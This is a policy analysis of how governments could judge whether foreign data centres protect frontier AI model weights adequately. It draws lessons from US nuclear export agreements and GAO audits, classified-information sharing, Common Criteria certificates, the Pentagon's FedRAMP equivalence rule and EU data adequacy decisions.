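Computing power used in training is easier to measure, but it is a rough guide. Belfield explains that governments use it because they often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. A model's danger can also change after a government has classified it, for instance when users find better ways to use it or when a public model catches up, whereas three kilograms of separated plutonium stays in Category I from one year to the next.

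A thief who steals plutonium has to carry it past the fence and perhaps across a border, so the host country's police or customs officers may still stop him. Someone who copies weights over a network may already be in another country, and the police can do little once the transfer is complete. The security of the weights therefore depends more on how each operator sets up its servers, which a finding about the whole country is less likely to capture.

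Nuclear sites are also few, and a national regulator usually licenses and inspects them. GAO notes that governments, including the US government, regard the protection of nuclear material as a national responsibility. A government that gives a nuclear assurance normally has an authority that can enforce it at every site.

Most host countries have no such authority for weights. If a government can't require a private data centre to vet its technicians or limit outgoing data, its assurance about the whole country can't be relied on much. The most important condition for making country-wide findings about weights is probably that the host government has a law covering every relevant site and officials who can enforce it.

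A country that wants American technology badly enough may accept broad duties. The National Academies report that the UAE's nuclear agreement applies the American conditions to all nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction, including those with no American connection. The UAE also agreed not to enrich uranium. It might accept a similarly broad law on weight security, though several other countries have resisted such terms in nuclear negotiations.

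INFCIRC/225 first appeared in 1975 and was still changing substantially in 2011. Belfield says the wider international system for nuclear energy took decades to establish. An AI guideline that took as long would arrive too late for the models governments worry about today.

The legal test itself need not take so long. When Congress passed the equivalence provision in March 1978, it gave the NRC 60 days to issue regulations on physical security. The NRC could work quickly partly because an international guideline, INFCIRC/225, already existed. A government could probably draft a similar export rule for weights in a few months, but it would have no comparable guideline to put in it.

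## What do consultation rights and visits add to a government's assurance?

A consultation right lets a government question another government's assurance, and a visit lets it check whether the assurance is true. American nuclear agreements usually provide for consultation but rarely promise visits. American teams have still visited many foreign nuclear sites with the host's permission, and they often found security below the international guideline. An assurance alone is not enough, although the visits can't show how common weak sites are.

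### What the nuclear agreements promise

For its 2011 audit, GAO read all 27 nuclear cooperation agreements then in force. Most let the two governments review and discuss whether physical protection is adequate. The agreements are generally reciprocal, so either government can raise a doubt. GAO mentions no deadline for a reply and no duty to correct a weakness. It found that none of the agreements gives the United States a specific right to verify its partner's security.

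A few agreements, or documents made under them, differ from the usual pattern.

| Agreement | What it provides | Does it promise access to a site? |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 27 | Review and consultation on whether physical protection is adequate | No, the partner decides |
| India (2008), through a separate procedures document | Consultation visits | Yes, at two plants for reprocessing used fuel |
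| Japan (1988) | Access to the places, data and equipment needed to account for nuclear material | Yes, but only if the IAEA is not applying safeguards as the agreement requires |
| Three agreements from before 1978 | No guarantee of adequate physical security | No |

Japan's agreement offers the broadest access, but the access is for counting material, and a team sent to count would not necessarily test the guards and alarms. The Indian document is closer to what a government would want for checking security. Both limit the intrusion, since Japan's agreement allows access only after a rare event and the Indian document allows it only at two sites. A host country would probably accept a similarly limited right to enter its data centres more readily than a right to enter any of them at any time.

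GAO also identified three countries that received American material before 1978 and never made the later commitments on security. American officials either did not know how well sites there protected the material or had not sent a team for decades.

### What happens on a visit

The United States began these visits in 1974. A team from several agencies discusses the partner's nuclear security rules with its government, then visits some facilities and compares their security with the IAEA guideline. The teams have mostly visited research reactors that hold highly enriched uranium.

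Some visits have led to improvements. At one site, a team recommended fences with sensors between them, cameras to check the alarms, and vehicle barriers. The Energy Department says the country made the changes. When GAO's auditors went there, they saw an armed guard outside the building and a 12-foot fence going up around it, but the host didn't let them inside.

Other visits achieved less. Representatives of one site called their visit a "tour", and the Americans gave them no written findings afterwards. The Energy Department objected to this description because the team had briefed the host government orally. By early 2011, the department had begun to hand out its briefing slides. At a research reactor in another country, the site supervisor rejected a team's criticisms, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guideline was open to interpretation.

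The supervisor's point about interpretation is reasonable, because people can honestly disagree about whether protection is comparable. Consultation lets two governments discuss what a guideline means, but it doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

Hosts had more reason to cooperate when they wanted something. GAO found that agencies had used pending export licences to obtain visits, including two cases since 2000 in which a country was waiting for highly enriched uranium. But one country refused American help with security at a research reactor for nine years, and the problem ended only when all its highly enriched uranium was removed. Two others would not accept help until they had reached agreements with the United States on other nuclear issues.

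Model weights could give a supplier this kind of leverage more often. Developers replace their models every few months, and a government could require the host to answer any open questions before it receives the next model. But the United States no longer requires export licences for weights, so it would have to put the condition in an agreement with the host country or persuade developers to put it in their contracts with data centres.

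### How often did sites meet the guideline?

GAO carried out its audit between September 2010 and June 2011 and published an unclassified summary. Its staff read the relevant laws and agreements, analysed a federal database of nuclear exports, and examined the available records of visits since 1974. They interviewed American and foreign officials and visited sites in four countries that held American material.

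American teams made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. They found that security met the IAEA guideline on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. Sites met the guideline on 56 per cent of the visits with known results.

The share of all foreign sites that were weak could have been higher or lower than 44 per cent, because the agencies did not pick sites at random. They gave priority to countries with large amounts of dangerous material, earlier findings of poor security, or new shipments on the way. Returning to weak sites would tend to raise the observed failure rate. But the teams went only where the host let them in, and a host with something to hide might have refused, which would tend to lower it.

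The visits also left large gaps. Since 1987, the agencies had aimed to visit every country holding Category I material at least once every five years. GAO estimated that they met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. It identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of highly enriched uranium but that the teams had never visited. According to the available records, the teams had also never visited four other facilities that still held Category I material, though the Energy Department's programme for removing vulnerable material considered protection at those four adequate.

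The teams were also slow to follow up, taking five years or longer to return after 13 of the 21 failures. In three other cases, the United States removed the vulnerable material within five years. The agencies complained that GAO had overlooked less formal checks, such as trips by laboratory staff and reports from American officials stationed in the country concerned. The complaint was fair, but GAO found no systematic process for monitoring improvements, so nobody could be sure that every weak site had received such a check.

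These gaps also affect judgements about the whole country. Officials told GAO that they used the visits, together with information such as country threat assessments, to judge a country's overall physical security. A team that saw only a well-guarded reactor could therefore give a favourable impression of a country that also had a poorly guarded storeroom.

Officials from the Energy Department and the NRC also told GAO that they had no list of the foreign storage sites that need American approval, apart from those named in one agreement. The NRC replied that partners must report all locations of Category I material and get American approval before export. These requirements would still leave officials without a list to consult years later.

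Energy Department officials thought the best measure of success was that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. GAO disagreed, because the United States kept such limited records of its material abroad. A lack of known thefts would be even weaker evidence that model weights are secure, because a thief can copy them unnoticed.

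### The search for exported uranium

Congress ordered the 1993 study that located only 1,160 of 17,500 kilograms of exported highly enriched uranium, and gave the NRC 90 days to report. The NRC's figures matched the partners' in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight cases the partner did not reply in time. The NRC wrote in January 1993 that it was working to resolve the differences, but officials told GAO that it never issued another report.

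GAO testified to the Senate in 2012 that 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium could be enough for a nuclear weapon. At that rate, 17,500 kilograms would make 700 weapons, though some of the exported uranium may not have been weapon-grade.

The federal database recorded exports accurately but was not designed to track the material afterwards, so officials could not use it to learn whether a reactor had burned the fuel or which facility now held it. Of the five partners that compared records with the United States every year, only one exchanged detailed figures for each facility. One year's report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the report for Euratom, which then represented 27 European countries, was one page.

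The Energy Department had a practical reason not to ask for more. If the arrangement had been reciprocal, the United States would have had to report on hundreds of facilities holding Australian material, and Australia on a few holding American material. A similar imbalance could arise with model weights if one country hosted many more foreign models than the other.

### Why the agencies opposed a right of access

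GAO recommended that the State Department seek access rights in new and renewed agreements, and suggested that Congress consider requiring them if the department did not. The State Department, the Energy Department and the NRC all objected.

The best argument against seeking access to foreign sites was probably reciprocity. The NRC warned that partners would want the same access to American sites, and that the United States might have to share sensitive details about its facilities with dozens of countries. GAO agreed that this needed care and added a warning to its recommendations. The problem would be smaller for model weights if the host country's own developers stored few models abroad.

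The State Department also argued that buyers could choose among several nuclear suppliers and would prefer one with fewer conditions. GAO replied that the department had given no further information to support this, and that security should never give way to a commercial goal. But the argument was partly about security because, as the Energy Department pointed out, a country that refused an agreement with the United States might protect its material less well.

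The State Department thought access rights were unnecessary because hosts had let teams into every site the teams had asked to visit under the agreements' consultation provisions. GAO replied that this might be technically correct, but that teams had reached many important sites only after long delays, or not at all. If the department was right, the agencies' failure to ask was a bigger obstacle than the hosts. However, GAO also mentioned access problems in some high-income countries, which are hard to reconcile with the department's claim.

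The NRC and the Energy Department preferred to put conditions on individual export licences. GAO objected that licensing checks happen around the time of the export, while the agreements often last 30 years or more. It cited the Indian procedures as evidence that a partner could accept access rights, although one document covering two plants is weak evidence of what other countries would accept.

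The State Department told GAO in August 2015 that it had taken no action because it did not believe partners would agree. It does not seem to have tested this view in negotiations. GAO found no such rights in the agreements that had come into force since its audit, and Congress had not required them by September 2016.

### What changed after the audit

Although the agencies generally disagreed with GAO's seven recommendations, GAO later counted four as implemented. In 2012, the Energy Department set out a formal method for deciding which sites to visit first, and in June 2013 it completed an initial inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad. By June 2017, it had also begun a similar inventory of American plutonium, which it expected to take years.

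The agencies did not implement three of the recommendations, which concerned access rights, yearly reports for each facility, and a central database of material abroad. The first two needed the partners' consent, and the agencies mostly made changes that did not require it.

In 2015, GAO identified seven countries that still held Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium, and teams had visited all seven since March 2010. But a visit to a country doesn't necessarily cover every site there, and GAO also identified 11 foreign sites that no team had visited for at least 20 years. Four had Category I material and seven had Category II. Together, the 11 sites held 3,588 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium.

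The sites that teams did visit seemed to be doing better. Between April 2009 and March 2015, teams made 53 assessments of 43 sites. GAO reported that 32 sites met the guideline on the first visit and 13 did not, which adds up to 45 rather than 43. With either total, more than 70 per cent passed. GAO called this an improvement, but the sites were again not a random sample. The earlier audit also counted visits rather than sites, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

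The Energy Department agreed that teams should visit the neglected sites but thought it had already done enough. It said political circumstances had delayed or prevented some visits. GAO replied that the department might not have asked to visit all the sites. Tabirian (2015) reported in the trade publication *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that an American team planned to visit one Category I site within six months.

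GAO's website now marks the recommendation as implemented, but the explanation there describes work that the Energy Department finished in September 2014, a year before GAO published its report. The explanation therefore doesn't show that anyone visited the 11 sites.

### Peer review as a middle course

The IAEA offers a check that is less intrusive than a visit by a supplier's government. Through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a country can ask a team of experts from other countries to assess its nuclear security against the IAEA guideline. The team advises, and the country stays responsible for its own security. GAO reports that the IAEA had completed 49 of these missions in about 30 countries by December 2010, when the agency had 151 member states, so only about a fifth had hosted one.

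Peer review avoids some of the problems of bilateral visits. A host may accept criticism more easily from an international team than from a government that also sells it fuel. American experts often take part in the missions without having to negotiate their own access, and the host doesn't become entitled to visit American facilities in return.

But a country with poor security can decline to invite a team. The IAEA also does not share what it learns on these missions with other governments, according to GAO's 2015 report. A recognising government might therefore know that a mission had taken place without learning whether the team had found serious weaknesses.

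A similar service for model weights would need a rule about who sees the findings. The host country could agree in advance to invite a team every two years and to show the full report to the recognising government. This would keep the international team but remove much of the secrecy. Someone would also have to write the team's guideline, and governments would need experts who could examine a data centre without learning how to steal the weights.

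### A consultation clause for model weights

A clause for model weights needs more detail than the nuclear agreements contain. The design below is inferred from how those agreements have worked. GAO does not propose it, and the deadlines are illustrative.

The clause should list the events that entitle the recognising government to an answer. These should include:

- a suspected break-in or theft
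- a failed or overdue audit
- a change in who owns or runs the data centre
- a new law or order that gives the host state access to the machines
- a newly discovered flaw in the equipment that protects the weights
- a plan to store a more dangerous model there

The recognising government should also be able to ask questions when it has other good reasons for concern, such as an intelligence report. It shouldn't have to prove a breach first, because the host country will often hold the evidence. In return, it should give its reasons as far as secrecy allows, so that consultation doesn't become a way to harass a foreign competitor.

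| Step | Illustrative deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator reports a suspected theft to the developer and both governments | 24 hours |
| Temporary limits on the site take effect | Immediately after a serious warning |
| The host government gives a first answer | 3 days |
| The host government provides the relevant logs and audit reports | 7 days |
| The host government presents a plan to correct the weakness | 14 days |
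| An assessor or visiting team checks the correction | 30 days after the work ends |

The American-Emirati working group took ten months to hold its first meeting, and a delay that long would be far too long after a suspected theft. Without a strict limit on outgoing data, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Even a 24-hour deadline for consultation would not stop a theft in progress at a poorly protected site. Consultation is more useful for correcting weaknesses before a theft and for keeping the next model away from a site where one has been stolen.

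The operator should report a suspected theft without waiting for proof, which may never come. This duty to report should also apply when the suspect is a state official. Otherwise, the host government could order the operator to keep quiet about the kind of theft that the recognising government finds hardest to detect. A secret order might still stop the operator from reporting, so the developer should receive security logs directly from its own servers.

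A useful answer requires audit reports, but these could also help a thief. The two governments could let a few named officials read the full report on a secure system, without making copies, and send everyone else a summary. The operator should receive the findings in writing so that it knows what to correct. The NRC's worry about sharing sensitive details applies here too. The host country may reasonably refuse to share the reports unless the recognising government promises to protect them and not use them for spying.

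Temporary limits would reduce the danger while the two governments resolved a dispute. The developer could stop sending new models to the site, cut off maintenance staff's remote access, or move customers to another data centre. After a serious warning, the recognising government should be able to require these measures before the host agrees there is a problem. The limits would disrupt hospitals or ministries that depended on the model, so they should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the recognising government renews them and gives its reasons.

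If the host government doesn't answer or correct a serious weakness, the recognising government should be able to suspend recognition for one site or the whole country. The developer can enforce a suspension if it keeps the encryption keys outside the host country and the machines have to request them each time they load the model. It could then withhold the keys and shut down any machines still running the model, without the host's permission to enter the building.

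A host country may fear that the recognising government will use its suspension power in an unrelated dispute, for instance over trade or a war. The clause could limit suspension to the listed security reasons and provide for a quick review by a joint panel. The review should not delay the suspension, because going without a model for a few days does much less harm than letting an intelligence agency obtain its weights.

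### Why deletion is hard to verify

Officials told GAO in 2011 that the United States had never used its right to demand nuclear material back. A similar right for weights would have to require deletion, but the host could delete every declared copy and keep an undeclared one.

An inspector can watch the operator destroy the drives and check their serial numbers against a register. This shows what happened to the drives on the register, but does not rule out a backup on another machine or a drive that someone took out of the building a year earlier. The software's records are weaker evidence, because someone who controlled the machines could have changed them.

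Destroying the encryption keys is more reliable when the developer has kept them to itself. Any stolen copy that was still encrypted would then be useless. But someone who had copied the readable weights from a running machine's memory would not need the keys. The developer would have to show that nobody had done this since the weights arrived, which is much harder than showing that the drives are now empty.

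A right to require deletion is still worth having, because every copy the operator actually destroys is one fewer for a thief to find. But a recognising government shouldn't rely on that right to undo a mistaken decision to trust the host country. If a government would approve a site only because it could demand deletion afterwards, keeping the weights at home would be safer.

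## How do other security and data rules decide that foreign protection is equivalent?

Governments already judge whether outsiders' protection is good enough for secret documents, security products, defence contractors' files and personal data. Officials in these fields often use the word "equivalence" for quite different tests. Classified-information agreements and EU data-protection law do compare one country's system with another's. Under the main arrangement for security products, governments accept each other's certificates that a product meets a shared standard. The American rule for defence contractors' cloud services began as an equivalence test but now requires full compliance with the American controls.

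More sensitive assets usually get deeper checks or narrower recognition. One exception is that governments share military secrets with foreign states under a fairly flexible test, while the Pentagon applies a rigid test to unclassified files.

### Classified information

Under the US Arms Export Control Act, a country that buys American defence equipment must agree to give it "substantially the same degree of security protection" as the US government does. A 2007 US agreement with Japan on classified military information requires each side to give the other's secrets "substantially equivalent" protection.

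Neither phrase requires the partner to copy American locks and safes. But agreements of this kind usually restrict the documents to people with a clearance and a need to know, forbid the partner to pass them to a third country without consent, and require it to report any loss.

The agreements also match the two countries' classification levels, which can be awkward when the levels differ. Britain dropped its "Confidential" level in 2014 but the United States kept its own, so officials had to decide how British staff should handle American documents marked "Confidential". Two governments that graded AI models on different scales would have the same problem.

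A country that shares secrets uses a security survey to check its partner's promise to protect them. Its officials study the partner's laws and visit some of the partner's ministries and defence companies to see whether people follow those laws. The partner can usually do the same. GAO worked out how often nuclear sites fell short, but outsiders cannot do this for partners because governments keep the survey results secret.

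A survey covers the partner's system as a whole, but individual companies go through a separate procedure. A defence company needs a facility clearance before it may hold classified documents, and its own government grants one after investigating the company's owners, managers and premises. A foreign government that wants to give the company secret work normally asks the company's government to confirm that the clearance exists and is high enough, rather than repeating the investigation.

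This procedure would suit model weights well. The recognising government could survey the host country once and then ask for confirmation of each data centre's clearance. It would then know which buildings the host had checked, which it would not learn from a country-wide finding alone. Many host countries already have an authority that clears defence companies and could probably learn to clear data centres. The recognising government could not rely much on the confirmation, however, if the host state wanted the weights for itself.

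The American rule on classified contracts, published on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also helps define who needs clearing. It can apply even to contractors whose work doesn't require knowledge of any secrets, if physical security can't reasonably prevent them from seeing or hearing those secrets. By the same logic, a data-centre technician who only replaces cooling fans would need vetting if the job put him within reach of machines running the model.

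Even after a country finds that a partner's protection is equivalent, it still decides whether to release each document or type of information, and it can withhold its most sensitive secrets. American agreements of this kind generally exclude nuclear-weapons data, which requires a separate agreement. If the United States has misjudged a partner, it has exposed only the information it has already sent.

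A government could treat model weights the same way. Recognition would let a developer propose storing a model in the host country, but wouldn't by itself approve the transfer. Models improve quickly, so a host country that is safe enough for this year's model may not be safe enough for next year's.

Either government can normally end an agreement by giving notice, even for reasons unrelated to security. The duty to protect documents already received continues afterwards. In August 2019, during a dispute with Japan over trade and wartime history, South Korea announced that it would end their agreement on military information, although no one had shown that Japan was protecting Korean secrets badly. South Korea suspended the decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to expire.

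Classified documents resemble weights more closely than uranium does, because they can be copied without removing the original. But a stolen copy of the weights contains the entire model, whereas a single stolen document usually reveals only part of a programme. Matching the owner's own protection also doesn't guarantee security. In 2023 an American airman with a valid clearance posted classified Pentagon documents in an online chat group.

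### Certificates for security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to test its product. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept certificates from one another's certification bodies, so manufacturers do not have to repeat the tests in each country. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Jordan and Belgium brought the number of members to 33 in December 2024. Both joined as "consuming" members, which accept certificates but do not issue recognised ones.

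This is mutual recognition based on a harmonised standard. Canada only has to trust that the German certification body applies the shared standard properly, and doesn't have to decide whether German law protects a firewall as well as Canadian law does.

Members base that trust on peer assessment. Before they accept a new certification body's certificates, experts from other members' bodies watch it certify products. They repeat the assessment about every five years, checking the body's procedures and technical competence. Members therefore check a few dozen certifiers at most, instead of thousands of products.

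The members recognise only some certificates. The standard, Common Criteria (CC), has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which reflect how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. Under the original arrangement from 2000, members accepted certificates up to EAL4. The 2014 version lowered the general limit to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Members also accept certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements for one type of product that governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together.

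At EAL2, the laboratory tests whether the product resists an attacker with "basic" attack potential, the weakest of the standard's four grades for such tests. A certificate at that level is therefore poor evidence that a product would stop an intelligence agency.

The members lowered the limit because they wanted results to be comparable and reproducible across countries. A thorough examination depends more on the examiner's judgement, so two competent laboratories are more likely to disagree about the result. Similarly, RAND's experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Foreign certificates for SL4 would therefore be harder to accept than those for SL2, even if everyone involved was honest.

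A smaller group of European governments went further under their own arrangement, SOG-IS, and accepted smart-card certificates up to EAL7 from qualified certification bodies. These governments had worked together for years on how to attack and test smart cards. So governments can raise the wider arrangement's limit, which is not a technical one, for a narrow type of product that they all know how to test.

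A member may also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds when it is considering the product for protecting classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a member could accept a firewall for its tax office but refuse the same one for its defence ministry. Members may also refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their law.

A member can leave the arrangement by giving written notice, and a certification body that fails its peer assessment can lose recognition for its certificates. The arrangement is not legally binding, so a manufacturer can't use it to force a government to accept a certificate.

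For model weights, it would be most practical to accept certificates for components. An assessor at a foreign data centre could rely on a certificate for the device that stores the encryption keys, provided it covered a strong enough attacker. The assessor would still have to check that staff had installed the certified version and set it up correctly. A certificate for a whole data centre would go out of date much sooner, because the operator constantly changes machines, software and staff.

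### Why "equivalent" came to mean identical at the Pentagon

American defence contractors often keep sensitive but unclassified files, such as engineering drawings, with a cloud provider. They can use a provider authorised at the Moderate baseline or above under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Moderate is one step below High. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained*, a clause in their contracts also lets them use a provider that "meets security requirements equivalent to" the Moderate baseline.

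Like a recognising government, the Pentagon had to decide how to treat protection that its own government had not approved. This regime doesn't compare countries, though, and the provider may well be American.

The clause didn't define "equivalent", and auditors and contractors debated what it required. The Pentagon answered in a memo that ExecutiveGov (2024) dates to 2 January 2024. To count as equivalent, a cloud service must meet every control in the latest Moderate baseline, and a third-party assessor recognised by FedRAMP must verify this. The fifth revision of the baseline has 323 controls.

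The provider must give the contractor a security plan, an assessment plan, the assessor's report and a "plan of action and milestones", a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The assessment must be repeated every year. A Pentagon centre that assesses contractors' cybersecurity also reviews the evidence.

A provider that fails part of the assessment cannot rely on a plan for fixing weaknesses. Federal News Network's *DoD's new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers* reports that the memo doesn't allow such plans as a way to meet the requirements. *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, a set of conference slides from the defence-industry association NDIA, explains that these plans are only for problems found later, during continuous monitoring.

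It can be harder for a service to qualify as equivalent to FedRAMP than to get FedRAMP authorisation. In the ordinary process, a federal agency can accept a service that still has some weaknesses if it thinks the remaining risk is tolerable. JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* explains that the equivalent route uses the same documents and process but does not end with an agency's authorisation.

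That missing step probably explains much of the rigidity, because with no agency to weigh a gap, the contractor would have to decide whether it was acceptable. Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance services, quotes the memo as making the contractor the "approver" of the cloud service. The contractor must also report incidents, even when the compromise happens at the provider. But contractors want cheap and convenient storage, and many know little about cloud security, so some would accept almost any missing control if the decision were theirs.

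The wording of the clause also encouraged this approach, because it compares a provider's security requirements with those in the baseline and doesn't describe an attacker that the provider has to stop. Without an agreed result to test for, an assessor can do little except check the listed controls one by one. The assessor may still have some latitude over how a provider meets a control, but can't waive it.

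The clear rule had some advantages. ExecutiveGov reports that David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, presented the memo as a remedy for ambiguity. A provider now knows what to do, and two assessors should reach much the same answer. But the Pentagon gave up the option of letting a provider protect files equally well in another way.

A recognising government could easily make the same mistake with model weights. If it required foreign data centres to have security "equivalent to FedRAMP High" and let operators or developers approve the differences, it would probably have to tighten the rule later. To keep the test flexible, it should appoint officials who can accept a different measure and require them to give written reasons.

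The duty to use an authorised or equivalent cloud service was still in force in 2026, but the checks around it had weakened. In July, the Pentagon paused much of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC), under which outside assessors were to check contractors' own systems. DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* tells officials to rely on contractors' self-assessments and selected government assessments. It keeps the contract clause in effect and doesn't mention the equivalence memo.

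MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force outlined reforms in October. The pause was still in effect in mid-November. Cloud providers still need their yearly assessment under the equivalence memo, but Pentagon assessors will probably visit fewer contractors, so government officials will have fewer occasions to read the cloud providers' results.

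Cost was one reason for the pause. The Pentagon cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also concluded from more than 1,100 responses to its review that "Compliance doesn't equal security," describing compliance as a check at a single point in time. Developers that store frontier models abroad can afford the fee more easily than a small business can, but a yearly check of their data centres would also show how secure they were only at the time of the check.

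MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports small contractors' complaint that unclear markings lead companies to secure entire packages of files when only a small part needs protection. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person firm, told Congress that the answer was to "aim the bar at the information that matters". A government that wants SL4 protection abroad should likewise say early which models need it.

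FedRAMP's "Moderate" baseline becomes "Class C" under new rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedScoop reports that the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP will stop taking applications under the old framework in June 2027 and plans to end existing authorisations under it by the end of 2028.

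The equivalence memo refers to the "latest" baseline, so providers have to comply with any changes to it. This avoids the long delays in American nuclear export law, but a host country that gave an assurance on the same terms would be promising to meet requirements it hadn't seen.

### Data protection in the European Union

EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a country that has an "adequacy decision" from the European Commission. According to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, this decision means the Commission has found an "essentially equivalent" level of protection. A decision can cover a country, a sector or an international organisation. The decision for Canada covers only commercial organisations, and the one for the United States covers only companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules.

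The phrase "essentially equivalent" comes from a 2015 judgment by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The court accepted that a foreign country may protect data by different means from the EU's, but held that those means must be effective in practice. This is a stricter test than comparing written laws.

The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulators and courts, and the power of its public authorities to obtain data, including for national security. The EU's data-protection regulators give an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission must then monitor the country and review its decision at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal the decision if protection gets worse.

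Anyone with standing can also challenge a decision in court, which is how both earlier arrangements with the United States ended. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court did so because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

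Under Safe Harbor, companies promised to follow privacy principles, but American national security requirements overrode those promises. The court objected to generalised access to people's communications and to the lack of any legal remedy. Under Privacy Shield, Europeans could complain to an ombudsperson in the State Department. The court found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies, and that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary.

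Both judgments were based on what the American government could lawfully do, not on how well Facebook guarded its servers. In the 2020 case, the court added that a contract between two companies doesn't bind the authorities of the country that receives the data. Companies that rely on contracts must therefore check that country's law as well.

The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. President Biden had issued an order in October 2022 that limited surveillance, and his government had set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Latombe also sits on the board of the French data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

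The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the review court was independent enough. It also held that intelligence agencies don't need permission from an independent body before collecting data in bulk, as long as a court can review the collection afterwards.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 on four grounds, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges don't make the court independent, that it isn't a tribunal established by law, and that bulk collection needs prior approval. He also objects to the President's power to update the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by November 2026, so the framework still seems to stand.

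The last of these objections is especially relevant to model weights. If a host government can secretly change its officers' powers, the recognising government may keep relying on a finding about rules that no longer apply. A written assurance should therefore include a promise to report such changes, though the recognising government could not easily tell whether the host had kept that promise.

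Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the EU-US Data Privacy Framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Some evidence supports this view. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the Commission had counted on to help oversee American surveillance, and left it without a quorum. BCLP, in *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge*, is somewhat reassured that the Commission can keep reviewing the framework as American law changes. But the Commission has a strong commercial reason to keep data flowing, and the court, not the Commission, ended the two earlier arrangements.

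The American government reasonably complains that a foreign country may have to meet a test that some member states never face. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Court of Justice has less power over a European agency that intercepts data directly than it claims over American surveillance.

### Do more sensitive assets get less recognition?

Most of these fields apply stricter rules when more sensitive material is involved. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement withdraw recognition when a product would guard classified information. Governments require stricter handling for higher classifications and can refuse to share the most sensitive documents. Under American nuclear law, partners need approval of each facility that stores plutonium, but not of each one that stores ordinary reactor fuel.

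The pattern breaks down when the four fields are compared with one another.

| Field | May protection differ from the home version? | Main check | What recognition leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Yes, within agreed handling rules | Survey of the country, then a clearance for each company | Anything the owner decides not to share |
| Security products | No, members share one standard | Peer assessment of certification bodies | Most certificates above EAL2, and classified uses |
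| Defence contractors' cloud services | Hardly at all | Yearly test of each service | Any service that misses a control |
| Personal data in the EU | Yes, if it works in practice | Study of the country's law, open to challenge in court | Countries and sectors without a decision |

Rules for military secrets tend to use more flexible tests of equivalence than rules for unclassified drawings. How flexible a test is seems to depend less on the sensitivity of the information than on who judges equivalence and how many judgements they have to make.

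A government that shares military secrets chooses its partners, has professional security officers to survey them and deals with perhaps a few dozen governments, so it can consider whether an unfamiliar measure works. The Pentagon, by contrast, has many thousands of contractors, each of which may choose its own cloud provider. A checklist makes sense when many people apply the test, or when those people lack expertise or have a financial interest in the result.

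Frontier model weights are closer to military secrets in this respect. Only a few developers produce these weights, and they would probably store them in a small number of countries. A recognising government could employ a few experts to compare foreign measures with its own, so it has less need for a rigid checklist than the Pentagon had. This argument would weaken if developers began keeping copies in hundreds of small data centres near their users.

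### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

Agreements on classified information are usually reciprocal. Each government holds some of the other's secrets, so each has a reason to protect them and to expect the same in return. Weight storage may be much more one-sided, because a host country with no frontier developers has no models of its own at risk abroad.

The Common Criteria arrangement depends on a detailed common standard and on certifiers who have used it for years, and neither exists for model weights. Governments could copy its peer assessments now, for example by letting foreign experts watch a trial assessment of a data centre. But until governments agree on what a data centre must withstand, the experts could judge only whether the assessor had been careful.

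EU data law gives the clearest precedent for treating the host state as a source of risk, but its remedies suit personal data better than weights. If an agency has collected someone's data unlawfully, that person may be able to have it corrected or deleted, or at least stop further collection. But if a developer's weights have already been copied, it gains very little by winning a case against the host state.

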